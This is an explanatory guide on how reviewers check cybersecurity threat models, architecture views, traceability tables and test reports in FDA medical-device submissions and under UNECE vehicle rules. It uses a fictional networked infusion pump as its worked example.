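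An FDA reviewer can reread a threat model, compare it with those of similar devices and return to it if someone discovers a new attack. But a threat model in a file may look thorough even if the engineers never used it.

Auditors on site have a better chance of noticing this. Under Italy's checklist, a company fails if its staff routinely bypass security processes to meet business objectives, or if known risks stay unresolved for long periods awaiting a decision from senior managers. A manufacturer is unlikely to disclose either fact in a submission, but an auditor might learn it by talking to engineers or asking to see the current list of open risks.

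The disadvantage is that the auditors may leave with only their notes. If researchers find a new way to attack the car two years later, the authority may have to go back to the manufacturer to find out whether the threat model covered it. Authorities in other countries could know even less, because they study an approval through the documents uploaded to the shared database, which may not include what the auditors read on site.

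## Checking the description of the system

Engineers look for threats by taking each connection in a system and asking how someone could misuse it. If they leave a connection out of the description, they will not list the threats to it or design and test controls for it. The list may still look thorough, because nothing on it shows that a connection is missing. A reviewer should therefore check the description of the system before reading the list of threats.

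The FDA wants this description to cover the "medical device system", meaning the device and whatever it connects to, such as hospital networks, cloud services and the servers that supply its software updates. A manufacturer does not run the hospital's network and cannot repair it. But in *Final Guidance* (2023), an FDA webinar on an earlier edition of the guidance, FDA policy analyst Matthew Hazelett warned that a company that considers its device in isolation is likely to miss risks from the surroundings. It may also miss controls it could build into the device against those risks. The FDA evaluates the surrounding systems only as far as needed to judge the device.

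The FDA also recommends that manufacturers plan for the least secure network they expect customers to have, and assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A manufacturer therefore cannot shorten its description of the system by declaring the hospital's network safe.

### An example: a networked infusion pump

Consider a fictional infusion pump that stands beside a hospital bed and pushes drugs into a patient's vein at a rate set by a nurse. It stores a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits, and warns the nurse if a dose falls outside those limits. Pharmacists edit the library on a drug-library server, which sends it over the hospital Wi-Fi to the hospital's 300 pumps. The pumps send status reports back to the server. Technicians service a pump by plugging a laptop into its USB port, and the manufacturer distributes new software from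 a cloud service.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the system through at least four kinds of architecture view: the global system view, the multi-patient harm view, the updatability and patchability view, and the security use case views. Manufacturers can put these views in the threat model and do not have to repeat material that appears elsewhere. If a view does not suit the device, the manufacturer should explain why it is missing.

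The number of views depends on how many ways there are to attack the system. A device whose only connection is a USB port will probably need one view of each of the first three kinds and a few use cases. A device with wireless and cloud connections may need several views of the same kind. The FDA proposed formal risk tiers in 2018 but later dropped them, partly because of public comments.

The FDA recommends submitting the first three views even with an application to run a clinical trial, along with use case views for functions that carry safety risks. It does not specifically recommend submitting a threat model with that application.

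### The global system view

The global system view shows the whole system, including every internal and external connection. The FDA says it should include, among other things, update infrastructure, hospital networks, cloud connections, intermediate devices and the patient's home network. A reviewer can use it to work out where an attacker could get in and what they could reach from there.

The diagram for the fictional pump has four main connections. Three link the pump to other systems: the drug-library server over Wi-Fi, the service laptop through the pump's USB port, and the manufacturer's cloud service through the hospital network. Each of these crosses a trust boundary. The fourth links the drug-library server to the pharmacists' computers. According to the text beside the diagram, the hospital operates the Wi-Fi, the server and the pharmacists' computers, while the manufacturer operates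 the cloud service.

A poor global view covers little beyond the device. Blue Goat Cyber's *12 Critical Threat Modeling Gaps in Medical Device Submissions* describes submissions that leave out the cloud, the hospital network, the update server or the service tools. The firm sells help with submissions and does not say how many it examined, so its guide is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often manufacturers make each mistake.

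A reviewer can also check the view against the software bill of materials. If the bill lists Bluetooth software but the diagram has no Bluetooth connection, either the diagram is incomplete or the product contains a dormant function that the manufacturer should explain.

### The detail on each connection

When a diagram shows a connection only as a line between two boxes, a reviewer has little basis for judging whether an attacker could use it. Appendix 2 of the FDA's guidance lists the details a manufacturer should consider providing for every communication path between two parts of the system, including indirect paths through a third part. An engineer or reviewer should be able to follow data, code and commands from any part to any other. Hazelett said that all four kinds of view should have this level of detail.

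The table applies the main items to the path between the drug-library server and the pump, as the fictional manufacturer first describes it.

| Detail | The manufacturer's answer |
|---|---|
| What the path carries | Drug libraries to the pump and status reports back. Data only, no software |
| Protocol, version and port | Encrypted web traffic using TLS 1.3 on port 443 |
| Handoffs between networks | Wired network to Wi-Fi at an access point, with encryption all the way from server to pump |
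| Authentication | The server and the pump check each other's digital certificates |
| Keys and passwords | The factory installs a different key in each pump. The text explains how the pump stores it and how the hospital replaces it |
| Sessions | Each transfer opens a new session, which closes after ten idle minutes |
| Unexpected events | If a transfer breaks off, the pump keeps its old library |
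| Unused functions | An old file-transfer service remains in the software, with evidence that nobody can activate it |
| Links to other documents | The related hazards, controls, tests and software components |

Manufacturers can easily neglect the rows on unexpected events and unused functions, because those rows cover things the product is not supposed to do. But an attacker may deliberately interrupt a transfer or look for a service the engineers forgot to remove. The FDA also wants a detailed analysis by cryptography experts if the manufacturer has invented its own encryption algorithm or altered a standard one.

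### The updatability and patchability view

This view follows a software update from the manufacturer to the device. The FDA gives the example of a programmer, the machine a clinic uses to adjust a patient's implanted heart device. An update will probably pass through equipment the manufacturer does not control before it reaches the programmer, so the design has to protect the whole path. The view should help a reviewer judge whether an attacker could use the path to install malicious software and whether the manufacturer could deliver a fix to every device in time.

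The fictional pump's manufacturer adds a digital signature to each update so that the pump can check who made it, then uploads the update to the cloud service. The hospital's drug-library server downloads and stores the update. When a pump is not treating a patient, it downloads the update from the server over Wi-Fi, checks the signature and installs the software. If a pump cannot connect to Wi-Fi, a technician can install the update from a laptop through the USB port.

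According to Blue Goat Cyber, weak submissions describe patching only in general terms, without analyzing signatures, failed installations or protection against rollback (reinstalling an old version that has known flaws). The FDA wants manufacturers to consider what happens if communication fails at different stages of an update. A pump that loses its connection during the download can try again, but one that is interrupted while replacing its software may not restart.

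### The security use case views

The FDA recommends use case views for every function through which a security compromise could affect the device's safety or effectiveness. These views should cover operating states, such as power-on and standby, and clinical activities, such as programming, alarming and delivering therapy. A reviewer can use them to see whether the security controls work in every state. The reviewer might find, for example, that a pump checks every message during an infusion but accepts anything from its USB port for the first few seconds after power-on, before the checking software has loaded.

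The fictional pump has four use case views: a nurse programming an infusion, a new drug library arriving, the pump raising an alarm, and a technician servicing the pump. The drug library view has to cover what happens if the new library arrives during an infusion and forbids the dose the patient is already receiving.

A poor use case view might state that the pump "sends and receives data" without mentioning what the pump is doing for the patient at the time, a fault Blue Goat Cyber also lists. Manufacturers can still combine some use cases. The FDA notes that one view can describe both programming commands and ordinary data transfers if they share a protocol, even though their clinical risks differ. The reviewer should then check that the risk assessment treats the two separately.

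### The multi-patient harm view

Engineers who study mechanical failures can often treat each device separately. Suppose each of 100 pumps has a one in 1,000 chance of a motor failure on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 motors fail that day is one in 10<sup>300</sup>. This reasoning doesn't work for an attack on a network, because the pumps run the same software. A message that stops one will probably stop the rest, and the attacker can send it to all of them within seconds.

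The FDA illustrates the danger with a network of bedside monitors that all restart at once. While they restart, none of them tracks vital signs, and the hospital does not have enough staff to watch every patient.

The danger can grow faster than the number of devices affected. Suppose a ward has 24 monitors and four nurses, and a restart takes three minutes. If one monitor restarts, a nurse can stand beside that patient for those three minutes. If all 24 restart at once, at least 20 patients have no nurse beside them. Multiplying the risk of a single restart by 24 would underestimate the risk of a simultaneous one.

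For this reason, a manufacturer may need to rate the simultaneous restart separately. The FDA notes that multi-patient risks may need a different assessment because they differ in nature, but it does not prescribe a method. The manufacturer could give the simultaneous restart its own entry in the risk assessment, with a severity that reflects a whole ward going unmonitored, and also rate how easily an attacker could exploit the shared network. If a reviewer finds only an entry for a single monitor restarting, rated as minor, the manufacturer has probably not considered the ward as a whole.

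Delayed care can also harm patients, even when no device gives them the wrong treatment. As an example, the FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go to another hospital. It also warns about software that is not a medical device but can affect one. For example, if the drug-library server also runs a program for ordering stock, an attacker might break into that program and use it to change the dose limits.

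The fictional pump's multi-patient view should start with whatever many pumps have in common:

- The drug-library server can change the dose limits on all 300 pumps.
- The update path can change the software on all of them.
- If the Wi-Fi fails, all the pumps lose contact with the server.
- The service laptop connects to only one pump at a time, but malware on it could infect each pump the technician services.

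These attacks differ in how quickly staff would notice them. Nurses would see at once that every monitor on the ward had restarted. Raising the dose limits would not change any infusion already running, but if a nurse later typed 50 instead of 5, the pump might accept the dose without a warning. The limits could stay raised for weeks before anyone connected the mistakes.

The FDA wants the view to explain how the devices and the wider system defend against such attacks or respond to them. Elsewhere in the guidance, it recommends that designers specify how well each component can work if it loses communication, including for long periods. The pump's manufacturer might write that a pump without Wi-Fi finishes its infusion at the programmed rate and keeps its last drug library. The FDA also points to a playbook that helps hospitals prepare for incidents involving medical devices and gives product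 developers more opportunity to address large-scale effects on patients.

A good multi-patient view lets a reviewer estimate how many patients one attack could harm and see what would limit the damage, while a poor one covers only one device and one patient at a time. Blue Goat Cyber suggests adding scenarios such as cloud outages, commands sent to a whole fleet and shared credentials. For example, if all 300 pumps accept the same service password, anyone who extracts it from a discarded pump can try it on the others.

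### Comparing two views

The fictional pump's global view and update view contradict each other, though each of the pump's views looks reasonable on its own. The global view shows updates travelling from the cloud through the hospital network straight to the pump, while the update view shows them going to the drug-library server first. The global view therefore omits a connection between the cloud and the server. The table is also wrong, because the path from the server to the pump carries software as well as data.

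This omission matters because someone who broke into the manufacturer's cloud service might be able to reach the server that sets the dose limits for 300 pumps, and might also reach the equivalent server in every other hospital that uses the product. Engineers working from the global view would assume that an attacker could reach the server only from inside the hospital. The multi-patient view, which covers only one hospital, would also need correcting. The reviewer should ask the manufacturer to analyze the threats to the new connection, because redrawing the diagram would not make the pump safer.

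Comparing the manufacturer's views of the system can reveal only contradictions between them, so a reviewer might never notice a connection that is missing from every view. Testing might still find it, and the FDA also asks manufacturers for evidence of how they decided where the system's boundaries lie.

### What vehicle assessors ask for

Under ISO/SAE 21434, vehicle engineers start with an item definition. An item is a component or group of components that performs a function for the vehicle, such as braking or remote unlocking. The definition describes what the item does, where its boundaries are and what surrounds it.

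The Italian transport ministry's checklist for Regulation 155 is similar and draws on the UN's interpretation document. The manufacturer's process for identifying risks may consider the system's function, boundaries, interactions with other systems, architecture and operating environment, including any assumptions. The word "may" leaves the manufacturer some freedom, but auditors should treat the requirement as unmet if the company assesses its vehicles without considering how they depend on and interact with other systems, or does not work from clearly defined assumptions.

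Neither the regulation nor the standard requires the FDA's four views, but an assessor can compare item definitions in the same way. If the definition for remote unlocking shows a command passing through the car's gateway, which relays messages between its internal networks, the gateway's definition should show the command arriving.

Regulation 155 also requires a list of the vehicle's critical elements, which the FDA does not ask for in this form. Under the ministry's checklist, these may include parts that contribute to safety, environmental protection or theft protection, parts that provide connectivity, and parts such as gateways. The manufacturer should be able to justify both including an element and leaving one out. The reasons for leaving elements out are especially useful to an Italian assessor, who has only three days to review the documents. A car's entertainment unit, for instance,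 could have a cellular connection and share a gateway with the brakes, even if it seems unimportant.

Carmakers face the same danger of simultaneous harm as device makers, because one company server may communicate with every car of a model. Yet the ministry's checklist has no item requiring a fleet-wide equivalent of the multi-patient view. The closest is a note on protecting a vehicle type from cyber-attacks. It allows a manufacturer to wait until an attack has happened and been analyzed before delivering some of the measures to stop it from succeeding against all vehicles of the type. Such measures could help against an attack that spreads slowly from car to car, but they would come too late for one that reached every car at once.

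The checklist also covers risks from servers outside the vehicle, so a manufacturer should consider some of the routes by which an attacker could reach a whole fleet. The manufacturer may still rate the harm as if only one car were involved, because the methods in ISO/SAE 21434 rate the effect on a single road user, and that rating is the same whether an attack hits one car or 100,000. An assessor will probably have to ask the manufacturer what would happen if every car of a model lost its power steering at once.

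## Checking the threats and tracing them to controls and tests

After checking the system description, a reviewer examines the threats the manufacturer identified. For each threat, the file should include a control, a test of that control and a judgement about the remaining risk.

### What the FDA expects in a threat model

The FDA recommends that a threat model identify the risks to the whole medical device system and the measures against them. The manufacturer scores each risk before and after mitigation in a separate document, the cybersecurity risk assessment. A reviewer can compare the two documents to find threats that the manufacturer identified but left unscored, perhaps by accident.

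The FDA says the threat model should cover risks from the device's whole life: supply chain, manufacturing, deployment, connection to other devices, maintenance and updates, and decommissioning. A traditional safety assessment might overlook these risks. For example, if a hospital sells an old infusion pump without erasing its memory, the buyer could extract the hospital's Wi-Fi password. Engineers who only look for ways the pump could injure a patient would probably not consider the sale, because no patient is attached to the pump by then.

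A reviewer can find more threats in the list of known bugs that the FDA asks manufacturers to submit with their software. A bug that occasionally freezes a pump's screen may be an acceptable risk when the freezes are accidental, but the FDA points out that an attacker might look for the bug and trigger it continuously. The FDA also wants manufacturers to design out any vulnerability in the federal government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, because attackers are already using them.

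### Assuming a hostile network

A threat model depends on assumptions about the device's surroundings, and the FDA asks manufacturers to state them. The FDA's example is the assumption that a hospital network is hostile, with an attacker who can alter, drop or replay messages.

Each of these abilities requires a different defense. A pump can detect an altered message by checking a digital signature. A replayed message still has a valid signature, so the pump also needs a way to tell old messages from new ones, such as a version number. Cryptography cannot make a dropped message arrive, so the pump has to remain safe without that message.

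The assumption undermines the common claim that a firewall protects the device. A firewall filters traffic between networks, but the FDA assumes the attacker is already on the pump's side of it, perhaps through an infected computer at the nurses' station. The hospital also owns the firewall and may have configured it badly. A reviewer should ask what an attacker could do to the pump if the firewall were not there. If the attacker could change the dose, the manufacturer has not controlled the risk.

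The manufacturer can still recommend a firewall as an extra layer, and the FDA lists firewalls among its examples of security instructions for users. But doing so transfers part of the risk to the hospital. The FDA accepts a transfer only if the manufacturer has assessed the risk, explained it to users and considered whether they can handle it. A hospital's IT department might be able to manage a firewall, but a patient using an insulin pump at home probably could not.

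Like the rest of the guidance, the hostile-network assumption is a recommendation. A manufacturer whose device connects only to one other machine, over a short cable, could argue for a milder assumption, but it would have to show that nobody can connect anything else.

### How engineers find threats

The FDA refers manufacturers to MITRE's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021) for help in choosing a method. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, wrote it with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC) and the consultancy Adam Shostack & Associates, and the FDA funded the work. The playbook grew out of training camps they held in 2020 and 2021, according to MDIC's page on it. It is built around four questions, listed by the training provider CITI Program: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job.

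MITRE demonstrates two techniques for finding what can go wrong, STRIDE and attack trees. STRIDE stands for six kinds of attack: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). Engineers ask whether each kind of attack could happen at each part and connection of a system. For the connection between a drug-library server and a pump, they ask whether the pump would accept a library from a fake server (spoofing) and whether someone could raise a dose limit without leaving a record (repudiation).

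An attack tree has the attacker's goal at the top, which might be "the pump accepts a dose limit that no pharmacist approved". The branches below show ways to achieve it, such as breaking into the server, logging in as a pharmacist or loading a library through the USB port. Engineers divide each branch into smaller steps until they can judge how hard each step is. Logging in as a pharmacist, for example, might require only a stolen password.

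STRIDE helps engineers cover the whole system, but because they examine one part at a time, they may miss an attack that combines several small weaknesses. An attack tree can show these combinations, but only for goals the engineers thought of. When a manufacturer explains its choice of method to the FDA, it should address such gaps, because saying only that STRIDE is widely used does not help a reviewer much.

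Experienced practitioners seem to work less formally than either technique suggests. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, interviewed 12 medical device security experts, who brainstormed threats and controls flexibly and relied on use cases and workflows to set priorities. The researchers also found that integrating safety into threat modeling was critical but that how to do it was unclear, and they recommended prompting engineers to consider harm to many patients at once. Twelve interviews cannot represent a whole industry, but they support the FDA's decision not to impose one method. When a team brainstorms, however, a reviewer cannot tell whether it rejected a missing threat or never thought of it. The team could solve this by including a short list of the threats it rejected, with reasons.

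### The list in Annex 5

Annex 5 of UNECE's text contains the fixed list of threats that vehicle manufacturers must consider. Part A lists 30 kinds of threat or weakness, illustrated by 67 numbered examples. Part B lists mitigations for the vehicle, and Part C lists mitigations for areas outside it, such as the manufacturer's servers. The manufacturer must implement the mitigations in Parts B and C that are relevant to the risks it finds.

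| Example of a threat (Part A) | Listed mitigation (Part B or C) |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Staff abuse their access to the manufacturer's servers | M1: controls that minimize the risk of insider attack |
| 4.1 Someone sends the vehicle false messages, such as fake satellite-navigation signals | M10: the vehicle verifies that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| 6.3 An attacker replays data to return a control unit to older software | M10, as above |
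| 12.1 Someone compromises over-the-air software updates | M16: secure software update procedures |
| 15.1 Someone tricks an owner or mechanic into loading malware | M18: user roles with the fewest privileges each person needs |
| 28.2 Debug ports or developer passwords left over from development let an attacker in | M23: cybersecurity best practices in development |

Many of the mitigations are very general. M16, for example, is a single sentence requiring secure update procedures, so a manufacturer that cites it still has to explain how the car checks an update. Part A also omits three kinds of data loss, numbered 30.1 to 30.3, for which Part C includes mitigations.

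A manufacturer does not have to act on every threat in Part A. Italy's transport ministry, following the UN's interpretation document, accepts that a manufacturer may rate a threat "not relevant" or its risk negligible. Threat 4.2, for example, is a Sybil attack, in which one attacker imitates many vehicles. A car with no equipment for exchanging messages with other vehicles cannot receive the false messages, and the manufacturer can prove this with its architecture diagram. If a risk is real but negligible, the manufacturer may argue that it needs no mitigation.

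A manufacturer can also replace a listed mitigation if it is "not relevant or not sufficient" for the risk, but the regulation requires another appropriate mitigation in its place. The ministry's checklist is more flexible and lets a manufacturer use a risk assessment to argue that an unlisted mitigation is appropriate, so that carmakers can adopt new or improved defenses. The file should explain why the manufacturer used another measure, left out a listed one or decided that none was necessary.

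The listed mitigation may not fit satellite navigation. M10 requires the car to verify that messages are authentic, but a carmaker does not control the satellites and cannot add a signature to a signal that lacks one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Revised proposal to amend the cyber security interpretation document* (2022) records that SAE International asked the UN working party in 2022 to clarify what Annex 5 requires for these messages. SAE raised the matter again in January 2023 and warned that Annex 5 could restrict vehicle design, depending on how authorities interpret it (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for amendments to the Interpretation Document*, 2023). A manufacturer could instead propose comparing the car's satellite position with its wheel speed and steering angle. Annex 5 suggests comparing data from different sources, but for a different threat, tampering with systems that monitor the vehicle.

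### From asset to treatment decision

Annex 5 tells a manufacturer which threats to consider but not how to analyze them. Most carmakers use clause 15 of ISO/SAE 21434 for that. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the seven activities of a TARA. The updating of a car's steering software can illustrate them:

1. Identify assets. The asset here is the steering software, and its integrity needs protection. Engineers also describe a damage scenario, in which the car turns without the driver's command and crashes.
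2. Identify threat scenarios. An attacker replaces a genuine update with an altered one. Engineers can use STRIDE for this step, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes, and one threat scenario may lead to several damage scenarios.
3. Rate the impact. Engineers rate the harm to road users in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. An unexpected turn at speed would be severe for safety.
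4. Analyze attack paths. An attacker might steal the key that signs updates, or install altered software through the diagnostic port. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that engineers can work down from the threat, as in an attack tree, or up from known weaknesses.
5. Rate attack feasibility. Each path receives a rating from very low to high. If a threat has several paths, the standard suggests using the rating of the easiest.
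6. Determine the risk value. Engineers combine impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5. In an example from *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020), a major safety impact and a high feasibility give a risk of 4, while a moderate impact and a medium feasibility give 2.
7. Decide on treatment. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes four options. The manufacturer can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with controls, share it through contracts or insurance, or accept it.

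If a manufacturer shares a risk, or accepts one because of an assumption, it records its reasoning as a "cybersecurity claim". An assessor should read these claims closely, because they show where the manufacturer is relying on someone else or on a condition that may change.

Because the easiest path determines a threat's rating, an assessor with only a few days for the documents should concentrate on finding easy attacks that the manufacturer has missed. If the engineers analyze the theft of the signing key, which is very hard, but forget the easier route through the diagnostic port, the whole threat receives a low rating. Forgetting a path harder than stealing the key would not change the rating.

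### A mandatory list or a free choice

A mandatory list makes it easier for an authority to justify a refusal. If a manufacturer never considered leftover debug ports, the authority can reject the application without arguing about whether a competent engineer would have thought of them. A shared list also helps authorities in different countries apply the same rule consistently and helps manufacturers with little security experience.

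Published attacks also often involve familiar weaknesses. Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven involved a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and four involved an attack on a cryptographic computation. Ten selected studies cannot show how common each weakness is in cars on the road. But Annex 5 covers debug ports, diagnostic access and updates, so a manufacturer that took those entries seriously would have examined mechanisms like those used in many of these attacks.

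Manufacturers may consider only the threats listed in Annex 5. GlobalAutoRegs' *Summary of Vehicle Cyber Security Workshop* (2022) reports that a workshop for countries applying the UN's vehicle agreements concluded that Annex 5 should not become the primary focus or a checklist, because this could make the requirements less effective. The workshop found that the main impact of Regulation 155 came from the TARA requirements. The list can also become outdated, because adding a newly discovered kind of attack takes a UN amendment, although an authority can still ask about the attack as an "other relevant risk".

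The FDA's approach avoids this problem, because engineers can fit the analysis to the device and add a new attack as soon as they learn of it. But a manufacturer may choose a respectable method and apply it carelessly, and the reviewer then has to notice any missing threats without an official list to check against.

The FDA recommends eight categories of security controls, including authentication, cryptography, event logging and recovery, and wants evidence that the manufacturer has implemented and tested controls in each. This ensures a minimum of protection, but a manufacturer could cover all eight categories without thinking much about who might attack the device or why.

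A mandatory list probably works best as a final check, after the engineers have done their own analysis. An assessor can often tell whether they worked in that order. If a threat model follows the numbering of Annex 5 and ends at entry 32.1, the engineers probably started with the list and added nothing.

### Following one threat through the pump's file

A reviewer needs to see what the manufacturer did about each threat, whichever method it used to find them. The FDA asks for traceability between the threat model, the risk assessment, the software bill of materials and the test documents. In practice, each item has a reference number, and a table shows how the items connect.

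In the fictional infusion pump example from the previous section, a drug-library server sends dose limits to 300 pumps, and the server and pumps check each other's digital certificates. This stops an attacker on the network from imitating the server, but it doesn't stop one who has broken into the server and can use its valid certificate. The manufacturer therefore adds another check, in which a pharmacist signs each new library with a key that never leaves a smart card.

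| Link | Reference | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| View | V2 | Multi-patient harm view: the server can change the dose limits on all 300 pumps |
| Threat | T14 | An attacker who controls the server sends a forged library with higher dose limits |
| Initial risk | R14 | Overdoses in many patients. Unacceptable |
| Control | C9 | The pump accepts a library only if it has a pharmacist's signature and a higher version number than the current one |
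| Software component | S22 | The program that checks signatures, with its version and end-of-support date |
| Test | P31 | Testers send an unsigned library, one altered after signing, one signed with the wrong key and a genuine old one. The pump must reject all four |
| Residual risk | R14b | An attacker steals a card and its PIN, or deceives a pharmacist into signing a forged library. Acceptable, because pharmacists check all changed limits on a separate computer before signing |

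The version number is there because of the hostile-network assumption. Without a version number, an attacker could resend an old library with a genuine signature and restore a dose limit that the pharmacists had since lowered. If someone later finds a flaw in the signature program, the manufacturer can see at once from the software component row that threat T14 needs attention.

Now suppose report P31 describes a different test, in which the testers connected a fake server with an invalid certificate and the pump refused the connection. T14 is about an attacker who controls the real server, so this test doesn't show whether the signature check works. The table still looks complete, because every row has an entry and the test is marked as passed. A reviewer would discover the problem only by opening the report and comparing it with the threat.

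The fault also affects the last row, because the manufacturer rated the residual risk acceptable on the assumption that control C9 works. Until someone tests C9, a cautious reviewer should treat the risk as unacceptable. Breier and Hou propose a similar rule for hardware attacks on vehicles, under which a component gets no credit for resisting attack until the manufacturer has the required evidence.

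Reviewers can also follow the table backwards, from the tests to the threats. If a control has no threat attached, the engineers may have copied it from another product or forgotten to record the threat it addresses. Few reviewers will have time to follow every chain in both directions, so they can start with the threats that could harm the most patients.

### The test reports

The FDA recommends four kinds of security testing:

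- Tests of security requirements show that the manufacturer built each function it specified. For the pump, this includes rejecting an unsigned library.
- Threat mitigation tests show that the controls work against the threats in the architecture views, including under difficult conditions. Testers might flood the pump with traffic and see whether it still checks signatures.
- Vulnerability tests search for weaknesses. Testers send malformed data, scan for known flaws, look for passwords written into the code and try to chain small vulnerabilities together. They also use fuzzing, in which a program sends huge numbers of corrupted inputs to see whether the device fails.
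- Penetration tests use skilled people to discover and exploit vulnerabilities, as an attacker would.

Requirement and mitigation tests follow the manufacturer's own documents, so vulnerability and penetration testers are more likely to find a threat that the threat model omits. When they find one, the manufacturer should correct the threat model as well as the flaw, because the engineers may have missed similar threats for the same reason.

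A penetration test that finds nothing can mean the device is secure or that the testers did not try hard. The FDA therefore wants the report to state the testers' independence and expertise, and the test's scope, duration, methods and results. Two days of testing the pump's Wi-Fi connection, for example, would reveal little about its USB port.

The manufacturer should state who ran each test and how independent they were of the developers. The FDA accepts independent testers from inside the company but notes that a third party may sometimes be necessary. Developers who test their own work may repeat the assumptions they made when designing it, and they have a reason to play down what they find.

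If a third party did the testing, the FDA asks for the original report. A manufacturer's summary could leave out a finding or make the test sound broader than it was. The manufacturer adds its own assessment of the findings and explains why it decided not to fix any of them. If it postpones a fix, it should state when the update will come, whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it, and how long the update will take to reach them.

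Vehicle manufacturers must also do "appropriate and sufficient" testing before approval, and an authority must refuse to approve a vehicle without it. In its checklist, the Italian ministry suggests similar evidence: what the manufacturer tested, why and how, who did the testing, and what counted as a pass.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Vehicle authorities rely partly on the manufacturer's reports and partly on tests. UNECE's text requires the authority or its technical service to test a vehicle, either alone or with the manufacturer. The tests cover a sample, "focused but not limited to" the risks that the risk assessment rated as high. The Italian procedure focuses on risks that the analysis rated as "relevant", which could be a wider group.

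The weakness is that the manufacturer supplies the ratings. If it underrates a risk, it may put too little effort into the control, and the authority is also less likely to test that control.

This can happen even if the manufacturer is honest. ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility, and Breier and Hou show that two of them rate every attack requiring physical access as very low. They give the same rating to extracting a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debug port as to extracting a key from a specially evaluated security chip. Yet an attacker could buy a used component, extract the shared key at home and use it against other cars. An assessor who sampled only high-rated risks would never test the port.

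Italian assessors also consult Annex 5 when they choose tests, and they might still pick the port because the annex lists both debug ports and key extraction. The words "not limited to" also allow an authority to test low-rated risks.

Testing a few low-rated risks at random would not help much. Suppose a manufacturer gives 180 risks a low rating and is wrong about ten of them. An assessor who tested five at random would have only about a 25% chance of including any of the ten. It would be better to pick low-rated risks with a severe impact, because a mistaken feasibility rating could be the only reason they were left out of the sample.

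## Checking how attack likelihood was rated

A manufacturer that rates a threat too low may not build a control for it, and a vehicle authority that concentrates its tests on high-rated risks may never try the attack. Severity is usually easier to check than likelihood, because a clinician can judge what a tenfold overdose does to a patient. In both regimes, manufacturers mostly rate how difficult an attack would be instead of estimating how often it will happen.

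### Why attacks have no failure rate

Device makers already have a method for rating the risk of accidental failures. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and companies often score each and multiply the two scores. If a company has 10,000 pumps in use and 20 batteries fail each year, it can expect about 20 failures next year, and it can measure the improvement if it fits a better battery.

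The likelihood of an attack can't be estimated from past incidents. If nobody has attacked a pump in five years, the pump may be secure, or perhaps nobody with the right skills has looked at it. Attacks also differ from accidental failures, such as a battery failing, because an attacker chooses the target, the moment and the route. This is why the FDA rules out calculating likelihood from past incidents or modeling. It acknowledges that this departs from the basic approach of ISO 14971, and recommends separate but connected assessments for safety and security.

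The FDA's claim is a strong one. An insurer with thousands of hospital customers might forecast fairly well how many of them will suffer a ransomware attack next year. But it could not predict whether someone will exploit a particular flaw in a particular pump, which is closer to what a threat model has to address.

Manufacturers keep separate security and safety assessments, but a security risk that could injure patients belongs in both, and the safety assessment uses probabilities. When a company copies the risk across, it might turn "hard to exploit" into "one in a million", which would look like a measured rate, such as how often a battery fails, although nobody had measured it. The FDA asks manufacturers to submit their method for transferring security risks into the safety assessment, so a reviewer can check it for invented probabilities.

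### Exploitability and the two routes to a rating

The FDA replaces probability with exploitability, meaning how readily an attacker could use a vulnerability. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA lets the manufacturer either assume the worst case and add appropriate controls, or justify a more moderate rating that is reasonable for the device's whole life and explain how it controls the risk.

Assuming the worst case is easier to review, because nobody has to argue about how skilled attackers are. A manufacturer will probably prefer to rate the likelihood of an attack when a control is expensive. For example, breaking into a pump through its service port might take a specialist three weeks in a laboratory. "Hard to exploit" may be a fair description when the pump goes on sale, but the hospital could still be using it ten years later, when the tools may be cheaper and the method public,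 so the manufacturer has to defend the rating for that later date too.

Penetration tests are useful evidence of how likely an attack is. The FDA expects that attackers will find it easier over time to repeat whatever a tester managed, so a tester's unusual skill supports a low likelihood rating only if that skill stays rare. The FDA wants manufacturers to design out any vulnerability in the federal catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, so neither test results nor tester skill is a suitable basis for rating one.

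### The 2016 matrix

The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use includes an example matrix that sets exploitability against the severity of patient harm. The guidance suggests five levels of severity:

- Negligible: inconvenience or temporary discomfort.
- Minor: temporary injury that needs no professional treatment.
- Serious: injury that needs professional treatment.
- Critical: permanent impairment or life-threatening injury.
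- Catastrophic: death.

The manufacturer places the vulnerability on the matrix and decides whether the risk is controlled or uncontrolled, which determines how urgently it must act. The FDA recognizes that some cases will be unclear but still recommends choosing one of the two.

The same guidance gives two examples of risks that qualify as controlled for different reasons. In one, a researcher publishes code that exploits an old flaw in database software used by a laboratory analyzer. The flaw is easy to exploit, but it only lets an intruder read patient records, not alter them. The manufacturer rates the risk as controlled because the guidance does not count loss of confidential information as patient harm. In the other, a device has an open, unused communication port, but an attacker needs physical access to load new software, and the manufacturer again finds the risk acceptable.

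A reviewer should be more cautious about the rating for the port, because it depends on attackers needing physical access, and someone may find a way around that. The rating for the database depends on what the flaw lets an intruder do, which publishing more attack code would not change.

The FDA also accepts an older convention of setting the probability to one when there are no data. This avoids understating the risk, but it leaves only severity to separate one risk from another. A flaw that anyone on the hospital Wi-Fi could exploit then ranks the same as an equally severe one that requires a laboratory.

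The FDA suggests a scoring tool instead, and gives the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as an example. CVSS is a public standard that converts judgements about a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. Seth Carmody, an FDA cybersecurity project manager, also suggested it for the exploitability axis, according to the trade site DOTmed.

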